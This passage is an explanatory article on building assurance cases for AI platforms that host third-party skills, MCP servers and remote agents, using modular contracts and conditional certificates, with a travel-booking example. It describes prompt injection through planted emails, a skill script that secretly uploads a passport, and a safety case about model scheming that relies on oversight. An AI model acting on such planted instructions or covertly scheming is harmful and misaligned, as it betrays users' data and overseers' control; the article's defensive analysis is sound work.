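# Assurance cases for AI platforms that connect third-party agents and plugins

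## What connects to a platform, and what an assurance case has to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car, healthcare and high-rise building industries later adopted them. Since 2024, researchers have sketched safety cases for the most capable AI models.

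It is hard to make an assurance case for an AI platform that lets outside software connect to it. Such a platform is usually built around an agent, a language model that works in a loop: it reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call. Other people own much of what the agent uses and can change it at will. The host platform is the system that outside components connect to, and its operator has to make the overall case. A component is any third-party agent, plugin, skill or tool server connected to the platform, and its provider is the party that makes or runs it.

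### Four kinds of component

A component can be code installed on the platform or a skill, which is a folder of written instructions with optional scripts. It can also be an agent that another company runs, or a remote server whose tools the platform's agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. These components differ in how much of them the operator can inspect and how much the platform can restrict them.

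| Component | What the operator can inspect | What the platform can restrict | What the operator never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed code | The files, as they stand at installation | Access to files, network and other programs | What becomes of data after the code has sent it out |
| Skill | Instructions and scripts, as they stand at installation | The agent's tools, and the environment where scripts run | Everything the instructions could lead a model to do across all future requests |
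| Remote MCP server | Tool descriptions, and each call and answer | Which tools the agent calls and what data goes into a call | The server's code, and its use of the data |
| Remote agent | Messages, and actions that pass through the platform | The money, documents and access it receives | Its instructions, its reasoning and its dealings elsewhere |

Operators can do the most to check and restrict third-party components when the code is installed, but many platforms don't take advantage of this. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that on OpenClaw, a large open-source agent framework, developers install a component with one command and it runs with the agent's full system privileges. A sandbox would limit the component to the files and connections it has permission to use. Reading the component's files provides only a limited check,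 because the component can download more code when it runs.

Skills look like the easiest components to inspect because most of their content is ordinary prose. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The official Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. A skill's folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and other resources. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when it judges the skill relevant to a request, and the other files when the task requires them.

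*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out an odd consequence of that staged loading. When the instructions direct the agent to run a script, the model reads only the script's output, not its source. The agent therefore acts on the result of code it hasn't seen, though the operator may have read it.

A skill's author can also list the tools that the skill may use. The specification marks this field as experimental, with support that may vary. Li and colleagues found such variation among Anthropic's own products. Claude Code, its coding agent, applies the list when authorising tool use, but its toolkit for building agents ignores the list. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and can run with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, where isolation is optional. An operator who claims that a skill "is confined" therefore has to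 name the software that runs it.

Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could require five hundred separate connectors. MCP, which dates from November 2024, is a shared protocol, so each application and each tool needs to support only that one standard. A server declares its tools with schemas, which give the names and types of inputs and outputs. The schemas help the platform check the form of a call, but they do not list the powers that the server uses. In Bhardwaj's example, a server offers to "search files" but also executes arbitrary commands, and nothing in the protocol would detect this. In an assurance case, MCP servers that run on the user's own machine belong with installed code, because the platform can sandbox them, which it cannot do with servers on the provider's machines.

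ChatGPT Plugins, an older format that OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, was stricter. It tied each plugin to a reviewed list of typed operations, and Li and colleagues use it as the baseline for measuring its successors. But the list limited only what the model could request, and the provider's server could still do anything with the data.

Operators have the least control over remote agents. A tool server answers a particular call, whereas an agent takes a goal and chooses its own steps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) also raises conflicts of interest: a shopping agent supplied by another company might favour that company's products, and the client may have no way to inspect how it chooses. The platform still controls what it hands over to the agent. It can also insist on running the agent inside its own sandbox, so that every action passes through a point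 the platform controls, although the agent's reasoning may remain just as opaque.

### The elements of the argument

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which safety engineers wrote for their own use, ties an assurance case to "a defined application in a defined environment". In a hypothetical example, a platform installs a plugin that extracts tables from PDF files, and the operator wants to assure users that the plugin sends no document outside the platform.

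That statement is the claim, a proposition about the system that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, such as the sandbox's settings, which show that network access is off, and a log of 500 test files in which every attempted connection failed. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument is that a document can leave only over the plugin's own network connection, and the sandbox blocks that connection, so no document leaves. The context specifies what the claim covers, which is version 2.3 of the plugin in this sandbox with these settings. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported, such as that the operating system enforces the sandbox's network rule.

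A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose the plugin writes its output to a folder, and a backup program copies that folder to an outside server every night. The log is still accurate, but the "only" in the argument is no longer true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that in such cases reviewers too easily challenge the evidence, which is valid in itself, when the fault lies in the inference. It is then unclear how the challenge affects the rest of the case.

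Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of two common notations for assurance cases, draws the case as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Claims appear as "goals", references to evidence as "solutions" and the reasoning between them as "strategies", with context and assumptions attached at the side. The diagram may not contain loops, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly. The notation also includes challenges, which can target any element or link, including another challenge. The case's author puts a cross through whatever a challenge defeats.

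Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies CAE to AI and describes the argument as a rule that connects what one knows or assumes to the claim under investigation. *Goal structuring notation*, a guide from the software supplier Adelard, explains that the corresponding element in GSN, the strategy, is optional, so an author may link a claim directly to its sub-claims when the step is obvious. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the international standard for the structure of assurance cases, mandates neither notation and sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents.

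A tidy diagram can thus contain a poor argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template on AI and cyberattacks in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how confident one could be in the same template's conclusion. They found that a fragment with seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% in the whole. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and all necessary, and several separate lines of support for one claim could raise the overall confidence. Still, the assurance case for a platform with a dozen providers will have far more than seven parts, and some of them will describe software that the platform's operator has never seen.

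### Why a component's behaviour does not stay fixed

Classical safety cases rely on predictability. Lee and colleagues write that the same inputs produce the same outputs, and that once engineers have validated the system, the justification largely holds until the next design change. Feakins and colleagues stress that the case should still accompany the system from early development to decommissioning, but engineers usually knew when the design had changed. The behaviour of a component on an AI platform can change for four separate reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

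The provider may update the component. For skills, approval makes this worse because, as Li and colleagues observe, it applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content. Anyone who later changes the skill, including an attacker who has taken over the author's account, inherits the user's original consent. An operator can at least compare the installed files with the ones it approved. With a remote server, the operator has no files to compare, and the server's address and tool descriptions may stay the same while everything behind them changes.

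Someone may also replace the model behind the component. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that third parties maintain and may update without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration it assured. A skill's behaviour can change even when its provider has not changed any file in the folder, because a model has to interpret the instructions. Li and colleagues cite reports that models respond differently to the same attack inside a skill.

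An agent may also take different steps from one run to the next, even with the same component, model and request, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Bhardwaj cites experiments in which agents strayed from their expected paths even on well-defined tasks.

The remaining cause is the text that an agent reads as it works. An outsider can plant instructions in any email, web page or tool result, an attack known as prompt injection. Programs have a good defence against the equivalent problem in databases, because they send the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the data can never become a command. Li and colleagues explain that skills have no such separation, because the skill author's instructions and the material that the skill works on reach the model as the same kind of text. Prompt injection should be treated separately from random variation,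 because a failure that occurs once in a thousand ordinary runs may occur every time when an attacker has found the words that cause it.

### A travel platform

The example below is adapted from the travel contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, in which a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit the family to at most 2,000 EUR, including fees, and may send the passport only to the designated consulate. Ciliberto and colleagues consider one agent under one contract, while the adaptation divides the work among three components on an imaginary platform.

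A travel platform acts for the family. It has installed an itinerary skill, whose instructions and scripts plan the route and suggest hotels. It takes payments through a payment company's remote MCP server. It also connects to the travel agency's booking agent, which runs on the agency's machines, negotiates with hotels and deals with the visa application. The operator wants to make two claims, which have to hold at every moment of the trip's preparation:

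- committed spending ≤ 2,000 EUR, including fees;
- recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}, meaning that nobody except the consulate ever receives it.

The word "committed" means that a booking the family must pay for next month counts today, so the operator cannot establish the spending claim by looking at the bank balance. Both claims are also narrow. They would still be true if the itinerary were dull, the hotel were bad, the visa never came or the family took no trip at all.

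Each component can break them in its own way. A script in the itinerary skill could upload the passport file while returning a harmless-looking list of museums. The payment company could add a 6% charge overnight. If the booking agent has already committed 1,900 EUR, the total becomes 2,014 EUR, although neither party exceeded its own limits. The booking agent might prefer a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It might also open an email from someone who poses as the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to a new address, as in the original paper's example.

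The operator could ask the providers for promises. The payment company might state that every amount it quotes includes all fees. GSN can record this statement as an explicit assumption, which, as Adelard notes, can mark a point that another party addresses. The spending claim would then hold only if the payment company's statement is true. The operator can protect the passport without a promise, at least at first, because the platform holds the file. It can keep the file from the skill and the booking agent and send it to the consulate itself. Once the booking agent has a copy, though, no check on the platform can stop the agency from passing it on, and the claim depends on the agency not doing so. Whether a claim needs a provider's promise can therefore depend on the design, so the operator has to decide, for each part of the two claims, whether it can rest on such a promise or must hold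 without one.

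## Dividing the argument into parts joined by contracts

The payment company's promise about fees helps the operator only if it fits into an argument that also covers the itinerary skill, the booking agent and the platform's own software. If the operator wrote that argument as a single document, it would have to re-examine the whole document whenever it changed payment companies. Safety engineers had the same problem with aircraft and divided the assurance case into modules.

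Integrated Modular Avionics lets many aircraft functions share a set of computers, so engineers can add functions or move them between processors during the aircraft's life. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, explains that a traditional safety case wastes this flexibility because it justifies one fixed configuration, and each later change requires a new case. Justifying every possible configuration in advance would cost too much for all but the smallest systems. Kelly proposed giving the safety case the same modular structure as the system, so that engineers could replace part of the argument along with the part of the aircraft it describes.

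### Modules and away goals

A module contains the claims, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of the case. Its interface lists the claims it supports, its evidence and context, the claims that still need support, and anything it cites from other named modules.

In the host's module, the travel platform's operator argues that committed spending stays within 2,000 EUR. One step in that argument is that each charge stays within the limit stated in its payment instruction. The operator can't show this itself because the charging happens on the payment company's server, so it cites the payment company's module. In GSN, the symbol for such a citation is an "away goal", a box containing the other module's name and a claim copied from it word for word. The author of the host's module may not develop the claim any further, because its support belongs in the payment company's module.

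According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an author who links a claim to an away goal asserts that the away goal supports the claim and, less obviously, that the two were made in consistent contexts. A module's interface may hide the argument inside it, so a provider can protect commercially sensitive information. But Kelly wants the interface to show all of the context, even context attached deep inside the argument. He gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the severe effects of reusing a component whose assumptions nobody had exposed.

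In Kelly's method, engineers join two modules in three steps. They first compare the claims that one module needs with the claims that the other supports. They then check that the two modules' context and evidence are consistent, and finally that every item one module cites exists in the other. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds a check that the matching claims are strong enough. The consistency check is the hardest. In the working group's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week but the other supports it only for Monday to Friday, so more evidence about weekdays would not make the match valid.

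The engineers record a successful match in a contract, which lists the modules, the matched claims, and the context and evidence they judged consistent. If someone later revises a module, the rest of the case stands as long as the contract still holds. Kelly sketched a modular case for avionics in which a change to one application affects only that application's module, and not the other 13, provided its interface stays the same. This was a design on paper, so it illustrates the aim but doesn't show how much work the approach saves in practice.

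Kelly also advises authors to state needed claims as ends, not means. If a host states its need as "the plugin cannot reach the network" instead of naming a particular sandbox, it can switch to any sandbox that achieves this without revising its argument. He recommends asking only for the least that would be acceptable, because a provider can always exceed a minimum but may fail to reach an ambitious target.

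*Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a substantial industrial trial of the method. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, built a modular safety argument for an aircraft system with funding from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Kelly had proposed recording each contract as a table, but the engineers found the tables difficult to use because it wasn't clear what a table should cover, and it had no place for the reasoning that connects one claim to another. Away goals also named a specific supporting module, so replacing that module meant changing the one that cited it.

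The consortium, working with Kelly, turned the contract into a small GSN argument in its own module. In their example, the applications need the computing architecture to prevent undesired communication between them, and the architecture's module contains the claim that the applications are kept in separate partitions. However, the lower levels of that module's argument cover only partitions p and q. The contract module has to include this restriction explicitly, along with the reason the claim is still sufficient. The GSN standard now includes contract modules.

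### The algebra of assumptions and guarantees

In computer science, contract-based design defines the relation between modules precisely. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, credit Benveniste and colleagues with introducing the systematic use of contracts in design. An assurance contract for a part of a system is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about everything outside the part and G is what the part guarantees. The part satisfies its contract if G holds whenever A holds. In GSN, the word "contract" instead means a record of a match between modules.

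The algebra depends on the convention that G already includes its own condition. The payment server's guarantee is therefore "if instructions are authenticated, each charge stays within its instruction's limit", which counts as true whenever instructions are not authenticated. Engineers can rewrite any contract in this form without changing which parts satisfy it.

One contract refines another when it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A implies A′ and G′ implies G. The payment company's contract above would be refined by one that kept charges within their limits even for unauthenticated instructions, because it would assume less. A contract that kept the authentication condition and also guaranteed never to charge twice for one instruction would be a refinement too, because it would guarantee more. The operator can replace a contract with its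 refinement without invalidating the parts of the argument that rely on it.

When two parts with contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) work together, they have a joint contract:

- guarantee: G1 and G2;
- assumption: (A1 and A2) or not (G1 and G2).

The guarantee means that both conditional promises hold. The assumption is equivalent to "if both guarantees hold, then both assumptions hold", so the surroundings have to supply whatever the two parts assume, except what the parts already supply to each other.

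The formula in the list follows from two requirements on the surroundings. Together with G2, they must make A1 true, and together with G1, they must make A2 true. The least demanding condition that meets both requirements is (A1 or not G2) and (A2 or not G1). Multiplying this out gives four cases: both assumptions hold, A1 holds but G1 fails, A2 holds but G2 fails, or both guarantees fail. By convention, each guarantee includes its own condition, so it can fail only when its assumption holds. "A1 and not G1" is therefore the same as "not G1", and "A2 and not G2" is the same as "not G2", which reduces the four cases to the formula.

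Without the convention, the formula gives wrong answers. Suppose a thief sends an unauthenticated instruction and the server charges more than its limit. The payment company has kept its promise, which covered only authenticated instructions. But if G1 were simply "each charge stays within its limit", G1 would be false, so "not (G1 and G2)" would be true and the joint assumption would count as met. The joint contract would then appear broken even if both parties had kept their own contracts.

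### One module for each contract and each refinement

McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that provides assurance for ships and other industrial systems. In a project on an autonomous ferry, they first tried to write a single assurance case for safe navigation. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that this wasn't practically possible, because the argument needed too many elements with too many dependencies, and because responsibility was split among several parties who did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. An AI platform's operator is in much the same position with the providers of its agents and plugins.

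In this method, someone who knows contract-based design first lists the contracts of the system and its parts and identifies where one part's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. Each link is a refinement, because the guarantee must be at least as strong as the assumption it satisfies. The team then writes one assurance module for each contract and one for each refinement. An example system with three parts has four contracts, including one for the whole system, and four refinements, so it needs eight modules.

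Reviewers can examine each module separately. For a contract, they ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For a refinement, they ask whether the supplied statement could be true while the assumption that depends on it was false. The ferry shows why refinements need their own arguments. Its motion planner assumes it receives "all estimated obstacle state data", while the situational awareness system guarantees "predicted obstacle state data". The descriptions are similar, but only the planner's assumption includes the word "all", so someone has to argue that the situational awareness system reports every relevant obstacle.

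McGeorge and Glomsrud say that experts in radar, ship control or any other field can fill in the modules without knowing contract-based design. The theory determines which modules the case needs and what each must show. An expert receives a simple template that starts from the assumptions and concludes with the guarantee, and supplies the reasoning and evidence in between. Users of earlier templates by Nešić and colleagues had to learn the theory because those templates referred to its definitions and theorems.

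This division of labour is plausible, though McGeorge and Glomsrud support it with their industry experience and not with a trial comparing the two kinds of template. Experts still have to judge whether the contracts are complete, since the theory can't reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. This will be harder for the provider of a booking agent than for the maker of a ferry's control system, because it's difficult to list every condition on which a language model's behaviour depends.

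In McGeorge and Glomsrud's method, the argument for the whole system rests on an assumption of its own, such as "whoever takes payments keeps each charge within its limit", rather than directly on a part's guarantee. A separate refinement module contains the argument that the current provider's guarantee meets that assumption. This is particularly useful for a platform that changes providers, because the host's own argument stays the same. An operator that switches payment companies needs a new module for the new company's contract and a new refinement module.

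### A match and a mismatch

Suppose that the three parties on the travel platform offer these contracts:

| Party | Assumption | Guarantee, if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server | Instructions are authenticated | Each charge stays within its instruction's limit |
| Host | The operating system keeps the host's signing key secret | Instructions to the payment server are authenticated |
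| Booking agent | A person confirms each purchase | No purchase exceeds what the family approved |

The host needs each charge to stay within its limit, which the payment server guarantees, and the server needs authenticated instructions, which the host guarantees by signing them. The refinement module between them has to show that the host's signature satisfies the payment company's definition of authentication, including the kind of key and how long a signature stays valid.

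Under the composition formula, the joint assumption is "the key is secret, or a charge on authenticated instructions exceeded its limit". The payment server's guarantee rules out such a charge, so in practice the two parties need to assume only that the key is secret. They no longer need to assume authentication, because the host supplies it. The operator must now support the claim that the key is secret, or declare it as an assumption of the whole case.

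The booking agent fails the consistency check. The travel agency offers the claim the host needs, that no purchase exceeds what the family approved, but the booking agent assumes that someone confirms each booking. That assumption is false because the host runs unattended and completes bookings while the family is asleep.

The agency's contract now gives the operator no assurance. Under the convention on G, the guarantee counts as true whenever its assumption is false, so the booking agent would satisfy its contract even if it booked a hotel suite for 1,500 EUR against the family's wishes. The agency may have excellent test results, but if people confirmed the purchases in those tests, the results apply to a different way of using the agent.

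The operator can fix the mismatch by holding each purchase until a person confirms it, so that the host guarantees what the agent assumes. The agency could instead offer a contract that doesn't require confirmation, but this stronger promise would need new evidence. Otherwise, the operator has to support the spending claim without the agency's guarantee or limit the claim to attended use. Product standards call a condition like the agency's an assumption of use. The operator can spot the mismatch only because the agency wrote this condition down.

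### Circular reliance

The host relies on the payment server for the charge limit, and the payment server relies on the host for authentication. Kelly points out that two modules can support each other without any claim supporting itself, because the references may lead to separate branches of the argument. The reliance here is not circular, because the host signs its instructions regardless of how much the server charges. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group likewise permits mutual support between modules as long as the combined argument contains no loop.

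Some loops are harder to see. For example, the host might trust any sender whose instructions the payment server has accepted, while the payment server accepts any instruction that the host sends. The host's guarantee that it sends only genuine instructions then assumes that the server accepts only genuine ones, and the server's guarantee that it accepts only genuine instructions assumes that the host sends only genuine ones. A table of matched claims would appear complete because each assumption would have a guarantee next to it, but a forged instruction could pass through both systems without either party breaking its contract.

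The composition formula reveals the gap. Let p be "the host sends only genuine instructions" and q be "the server accepts only genuine instructions". The host guarantees "if q then p" and the server guarantees "if p then q", so the joint guarantee is only that p and q are both true or both false. The joint assumption is "p or q". Someone other than the host and server must therefore establish at least one of these claims, and the other then follows.

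Mutual reliance can also be sound because of the order of events. Suppose the operator verifies the first sender by hand, and each party's promise about the next instruction depends only on what the other party did with earlier ones. The server then accepts a genuine first instruction, so the host trusts a genuine sender for the next one, and so on. Each promise rests on an earlier event, going back to the operator's check.

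To find a loop, the operator has to know which of a provider's guarantees depend on which assumptions. Kelly's interface lists what a module supports and needs as a whole, which may not be enough when the provider keeps the argument connecting the two private. Assurance contracts attach the assumptions to each guarantee, so the operator can trace the dependencies without seeing the provider's reasoning, provided that the provider has listed them all.

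### Ambiguous words and hazards between modules

The algebra treats "authenticated" as a single statement that is true or false, but two companies may use the word differently. The host might mean that an instruction came from its own software, while the payment company might mean that the cardholder approved it. If someone tricks the platform's agent into ordering a second hotel room, the instruction is authenticated in the host's sense but not the payment company's. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in safety cases for AI, where two teams may interpret a "robustness claim" in substantially different ways. They attribute the problem to the lack of a standard taxonomy and propose one, but sorting claims into types wouldn't make two companies agree on what "authenticated" means.

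The literature offers only partial remedies. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests checklists of known errors, such as mismatched units of measurement, but concedes that some differences are subtler, such as a difference in speed between the processor used in testing and the one in service. Fenn and colleagues found it unrealistic to expect the contexts of independently developed modules to match directly, since one may describe things that the other has no reason to mention. The weaker test they propose requires that the supporting claim satisfy the needed claim within the needed claim's context, and that the two contexts be consistent with each other. They still describe compatibility of context as a complex issue that needs further work.

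A refinement module at least gives the parties a place to resolve the ambiguity, because its author has to write out both definitions to argue that the host's authentication meets the payment company's requirement. But an author who assumes the two definitions match will probably write a short, convincing argument for a false conclusion. The operator should therefore have someone from each side review the module, and ask them for a case that meets one definition but fails the other.

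Other hazards arise from interactions between parts even when every part keeps its contract. For example, the payment company's new charge can push the booking agent's spending over the family's budget. McGeorge and Glomsrud use a larger example from Koopman and Widen, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A car can protect its passengers and nearby road users but still delay an ambulance. This hazard arises in the city's transport system as a whole, so the analysis has to start from a guarantee for the whole system and assign each car part of it, such as staying out of emergency lanes.

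Kelly argues that a modular case can deal with the behaviour of the whole system. In his avionics design, a separate module covers interactions between applications, and the safety of each application is only one part of the overall argument. On the travel platform, such a module would contain the claim about total spending, including fees, and would belong to the operator because no provider sees all the amounts. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that modular arguments require a system architecture designed with properties such as independence in mind, so an operator can't make a platform with heavily interdependent parts modular just by dividing up its assurance case.

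Engineers who create a module for interactions still have to identify which interactions belong in it. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that a list of contracts isn't sufficient and call for a model of the system that shows what each part can do and is authorized to do. Without one, they write, failures that emerge from the whole system would be very hard to find. In Kelly's design, engineers can argue once for all configurations that the infrastructure prevents accidental interference between applications, but they have to examine intended interactions again for each configuration, so the work grows with the platform. An aircraft maker can do this before the plane flies, but the user of an AI platform may connect a new component in the middle of a task.

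## What a provider can attach to its component

When a user connects a new component during a task, the platform's operator has no time to write an assurance module for it, so the provider has to prepare one beforehand, usually without knowing which platforms will use the component. This module is a component case, a partial assurance case for use inside the platform's own. Makers of industrial sensors, car parts and railway signals already supply something similar with their products, and their industries' standards specify much of what it must contain.

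### Parts sold with partial arguments

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. Suppose a chemical plant buys a pressure sensor for a system that closes a valve when the pressure rises too high. The sensor's maker knows how and how often it fails. But the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the maker has no direct knowledge of the rest of the shutdown system, the conditions in the plant or the staff's facilities for inspection and testing. The plant's engineers know all of this but little about the sensor's internal design.

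The standard therefore requires the maker to supply a safety manual containing all the information the engineers need to build the sensor into a safe system. The engineers must then show that they use the sensor under the manual's conditions and that the whole chain, from sensor to valve, is reliable enough. The maker may state the highest safety level its sensor can support, but a system containing the sensor may not reach that level.

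Many buyers ask for a certificate instead. IEC 61508 doesn't require one, anyone can issue one, and it may cover only a few clauses of the standard. Any failure figures on it may describe the best case. The 61508 Association complains in *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) that too many buyers are satisfied with a certificate and never ask for the safety report, which is essential for the design. A product without a safety manual does not comply with the standard, even if it has a certificate.

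A maker can't supply some of the figures a buyer needs, because they depend on the buyer's own design. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* clause, part of a standard for communication between industrial machines, requires makers to explain how the buyer can calculate the response time of a safety function. Similarly, a payment company could give the travel platform's operator the formula for its fees, even though it doesn't know what the family will spend.

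Carmakers buy parts under a different standard, ISO 26262. It uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, such as a chip it hopes to sell to several carmakers. The supplier has to guess what the vehicle will require of the part and what conditions it will provide, and it records these guesses as assumptions of use. Each carmaker then has to show that the assumptions are true of its own vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part, or find another safety argument. A plugin maker is in much the same position, because it also has to state assumptions about customers it doesn't know yet.

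Railway signalling has the clearest division between the supplier's case and the customer's. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier can make a safety case for a generic product and list the safety-related application conditions that any railway using it must meet. The railway or its contractor makes a separate case for the specific application, which must show that the application meets those conditions. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British edition of the latest version, explains that national railways should be able to accept each other's approvals of generic products, but not of specific applications. Ireland's railway regulator, the CRR, accordingly requires a current safety case for each project, which may refer to the generic product's case. A plugin that connects to many platforms could have a single component case, but each operator would still have to argue that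 its platform meets the conditions.

### Guarantees with conditions that a machine can check

A signalling engineer can spend weeks checking application conditions before the first train runs, but an AI platform may have to check them in seconds. *Runtime Certification* outlined a way to postpone some of the certification until the parts of a system are combined, or even until they are running. In *ACM Transactions on Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, Schneider and Trapp turned the idea into conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. They showed how to write such a certificate, convert it into a model that a computer can evaluate, and use the model to assess safety while the systems operate.

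A ConSert offers several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. Safety experts examine the argument behind it before the product goes on sale, and machines check the conditions later. The usual example comes from farming, where a baler from one manufacturer can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another. Each manufacturer has assured its own machine, but there are too many combinations of tractor and baler to analyse them all. The baler's ConSert might offer full automation if the tractor's guarantees are strong enough, full automation only in certain areas if they are weaker, and otherwise a very restricted mode that is always available. When the farmer connects the machines, the software selects the best guarantee whose conditions hold. Hospitals that combine devices from different makers in one operating theatre have a similar problem.

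*Overture*, a guide from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, distinguishes two kinds of condition on a guarantee. A "demand" is something another system must guarantee, and "runtime evidence" is something the system observes for itself. Each guarantee joins its conditions with "and" or "or".

Suppose the travel agency writes a ConSert for its booking agent. The strong guarantee is that committed spending, including fees, stays within the family's approved total even if nobody confirms the purchases. The weak guarantee is that no single purchase exceeds the amount that a person has confirmed. The conditions might be:

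- strong guarantee: F and B and V;
- weak guarantee: C and V.

F means payment fees are at most 3%, the amount the agent sets aside. B means the host reports the remaining budget before each booking. C means the host holds each purchase until a person confirms it. V means the agency is running the version of the agent that it tested. The agency itself can observe V, while F is a demand on the payment company, and B and C are demands on the host.

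The platform first checks whether the ConSerts are compatible. If the payment company guarantees fees between 0 and 2%, the two match because that range lies inside the agency's range of 0 to 3%. For some properties, the guarantee must instead contain everything required. If the booking agent needs to pay in euros and dollars, the payment company's list of currencies must include both but may include others. Fraunhofer IESE's format records which comparison applies to each property.

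After this first check, the platform has to keep checking that the conditions still hold. If the payment company raises its fee to 6% overnight, F becomes false and the strong guarantee lapses. The host can fall back on the weak guarantee, but new bookings then wait until somebody in the family wakes up. The weak guarantee also supports less of the host's assurance case, because it covers each purchase but not their total. The host therefore has to track the total itself.

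Falling back doesn't always keep the total within the family's limit, though. If the agent had already committed 1,900 EUR, the 57 EUR it had set aside for fees would no longer be enough. Unlike a tractor, which can slow down when it loses a guarantee, a booking agent may be unable to cancel the hotel. The agency should therefore have written a stricter condition requiring the payment company to fix the fee for each booking when the agent makes it.

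Other details of ConSerts reflect their origin in machinery. Fraunhofer IESE's monitoring software takes a majority vote over several recent readings, so that one faulty reading doesn't stop a robot. With three readings, a condition that has just failed still counts as met until the next reading arrives. This makes sense for a noisy distance sensor, but an agent could make an unaffordable purchase in the meantime. A host that uses ConSerts for agents should check the conditions again before every commitment.

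The software also adds systems to its model one at a time, and rejects any system with a demand that nothing already in the model can meet. It would therefore reject both the host and the payment server, because each has a demand that only the other can meet, even though their mutual reliance is sound. The operator could avoid this by adding the host's signing service as a separate system, then the payment server, and finally the part of the host that controls spending.

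The need for a shared vocabulary is a larger obstacle. ConSerts suit industries where everyone follows the same rules and the possible kinds of collaboration are known in advance, as with tractors and balers. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies or similar institutions to define the terms. In its format, a condition without a value matches on its name alone, so a guarantee called "InstallationApproved" satisfies any demand called "InstallationApproved". One company's "authenticated" guarantee would therefore match another's "authenticated" demand even if the two companies disagreed about what the word means. MCP doesn't define the safety properties that a ConSert would need.

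Every condition must also evaluate to true or false. The agency's guarantee might depend on its agent never reading an email that contains planted instructions, and no sensor can detect whether that is true. The agency could instead require something the host can check, such as forwarding emails only from a fixed list of senders. But a listed sender could still forward a malicious message, and the agency would have to disclose this remaining doubt outside the ConSert.

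### The RobotCorp trial

AI developers have published safety cases for their models, and a company that builds on a model might hope to use one as a component case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this with Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5. Its example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

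Google DeepMind's case is about scheming, which in the trial means that an AI intentionally and covertly pursues an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming because it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. RobotCorp already had an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the team looked for new ways a coding agent could cause harm.

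Four people worked on the trial for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the developer of the method they were testing. Their backgrounds were in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. They took the roles of the domain expert who writes the safety argument and the manager who has to decide based on it. The method was meant to show whether the manager understands a safety case, but the team only designed tests of that understanding and didn't run them. The trial was a desk exercise. Nobody deployed a coding agent, and the team marked the evidence for its new safeguards "to be gathered".

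Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles to reusing Google DeepMind's case. Its main claim covered deployment inside Google and assumed that Google's own oversight was in place. They write that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They conclude that an argument presented as showing what the model couldn't do was really about the controls around it. The booking agent's guarantee on the travel platform had the same mismatch, because it assumed a person who wasn't there, but the travel agency had stated that assumption as a condition for the host to check.

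The second obstacle was the harm threshold. The case ruled out "severe harm", which Barrett and colleagues had interpreted in an earlier review as more than $1 billion in damage. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Even a perfect argument that the model could never cause $1 billion in damage would not rule out a $50 million loss, five times RobotCorp's limit.

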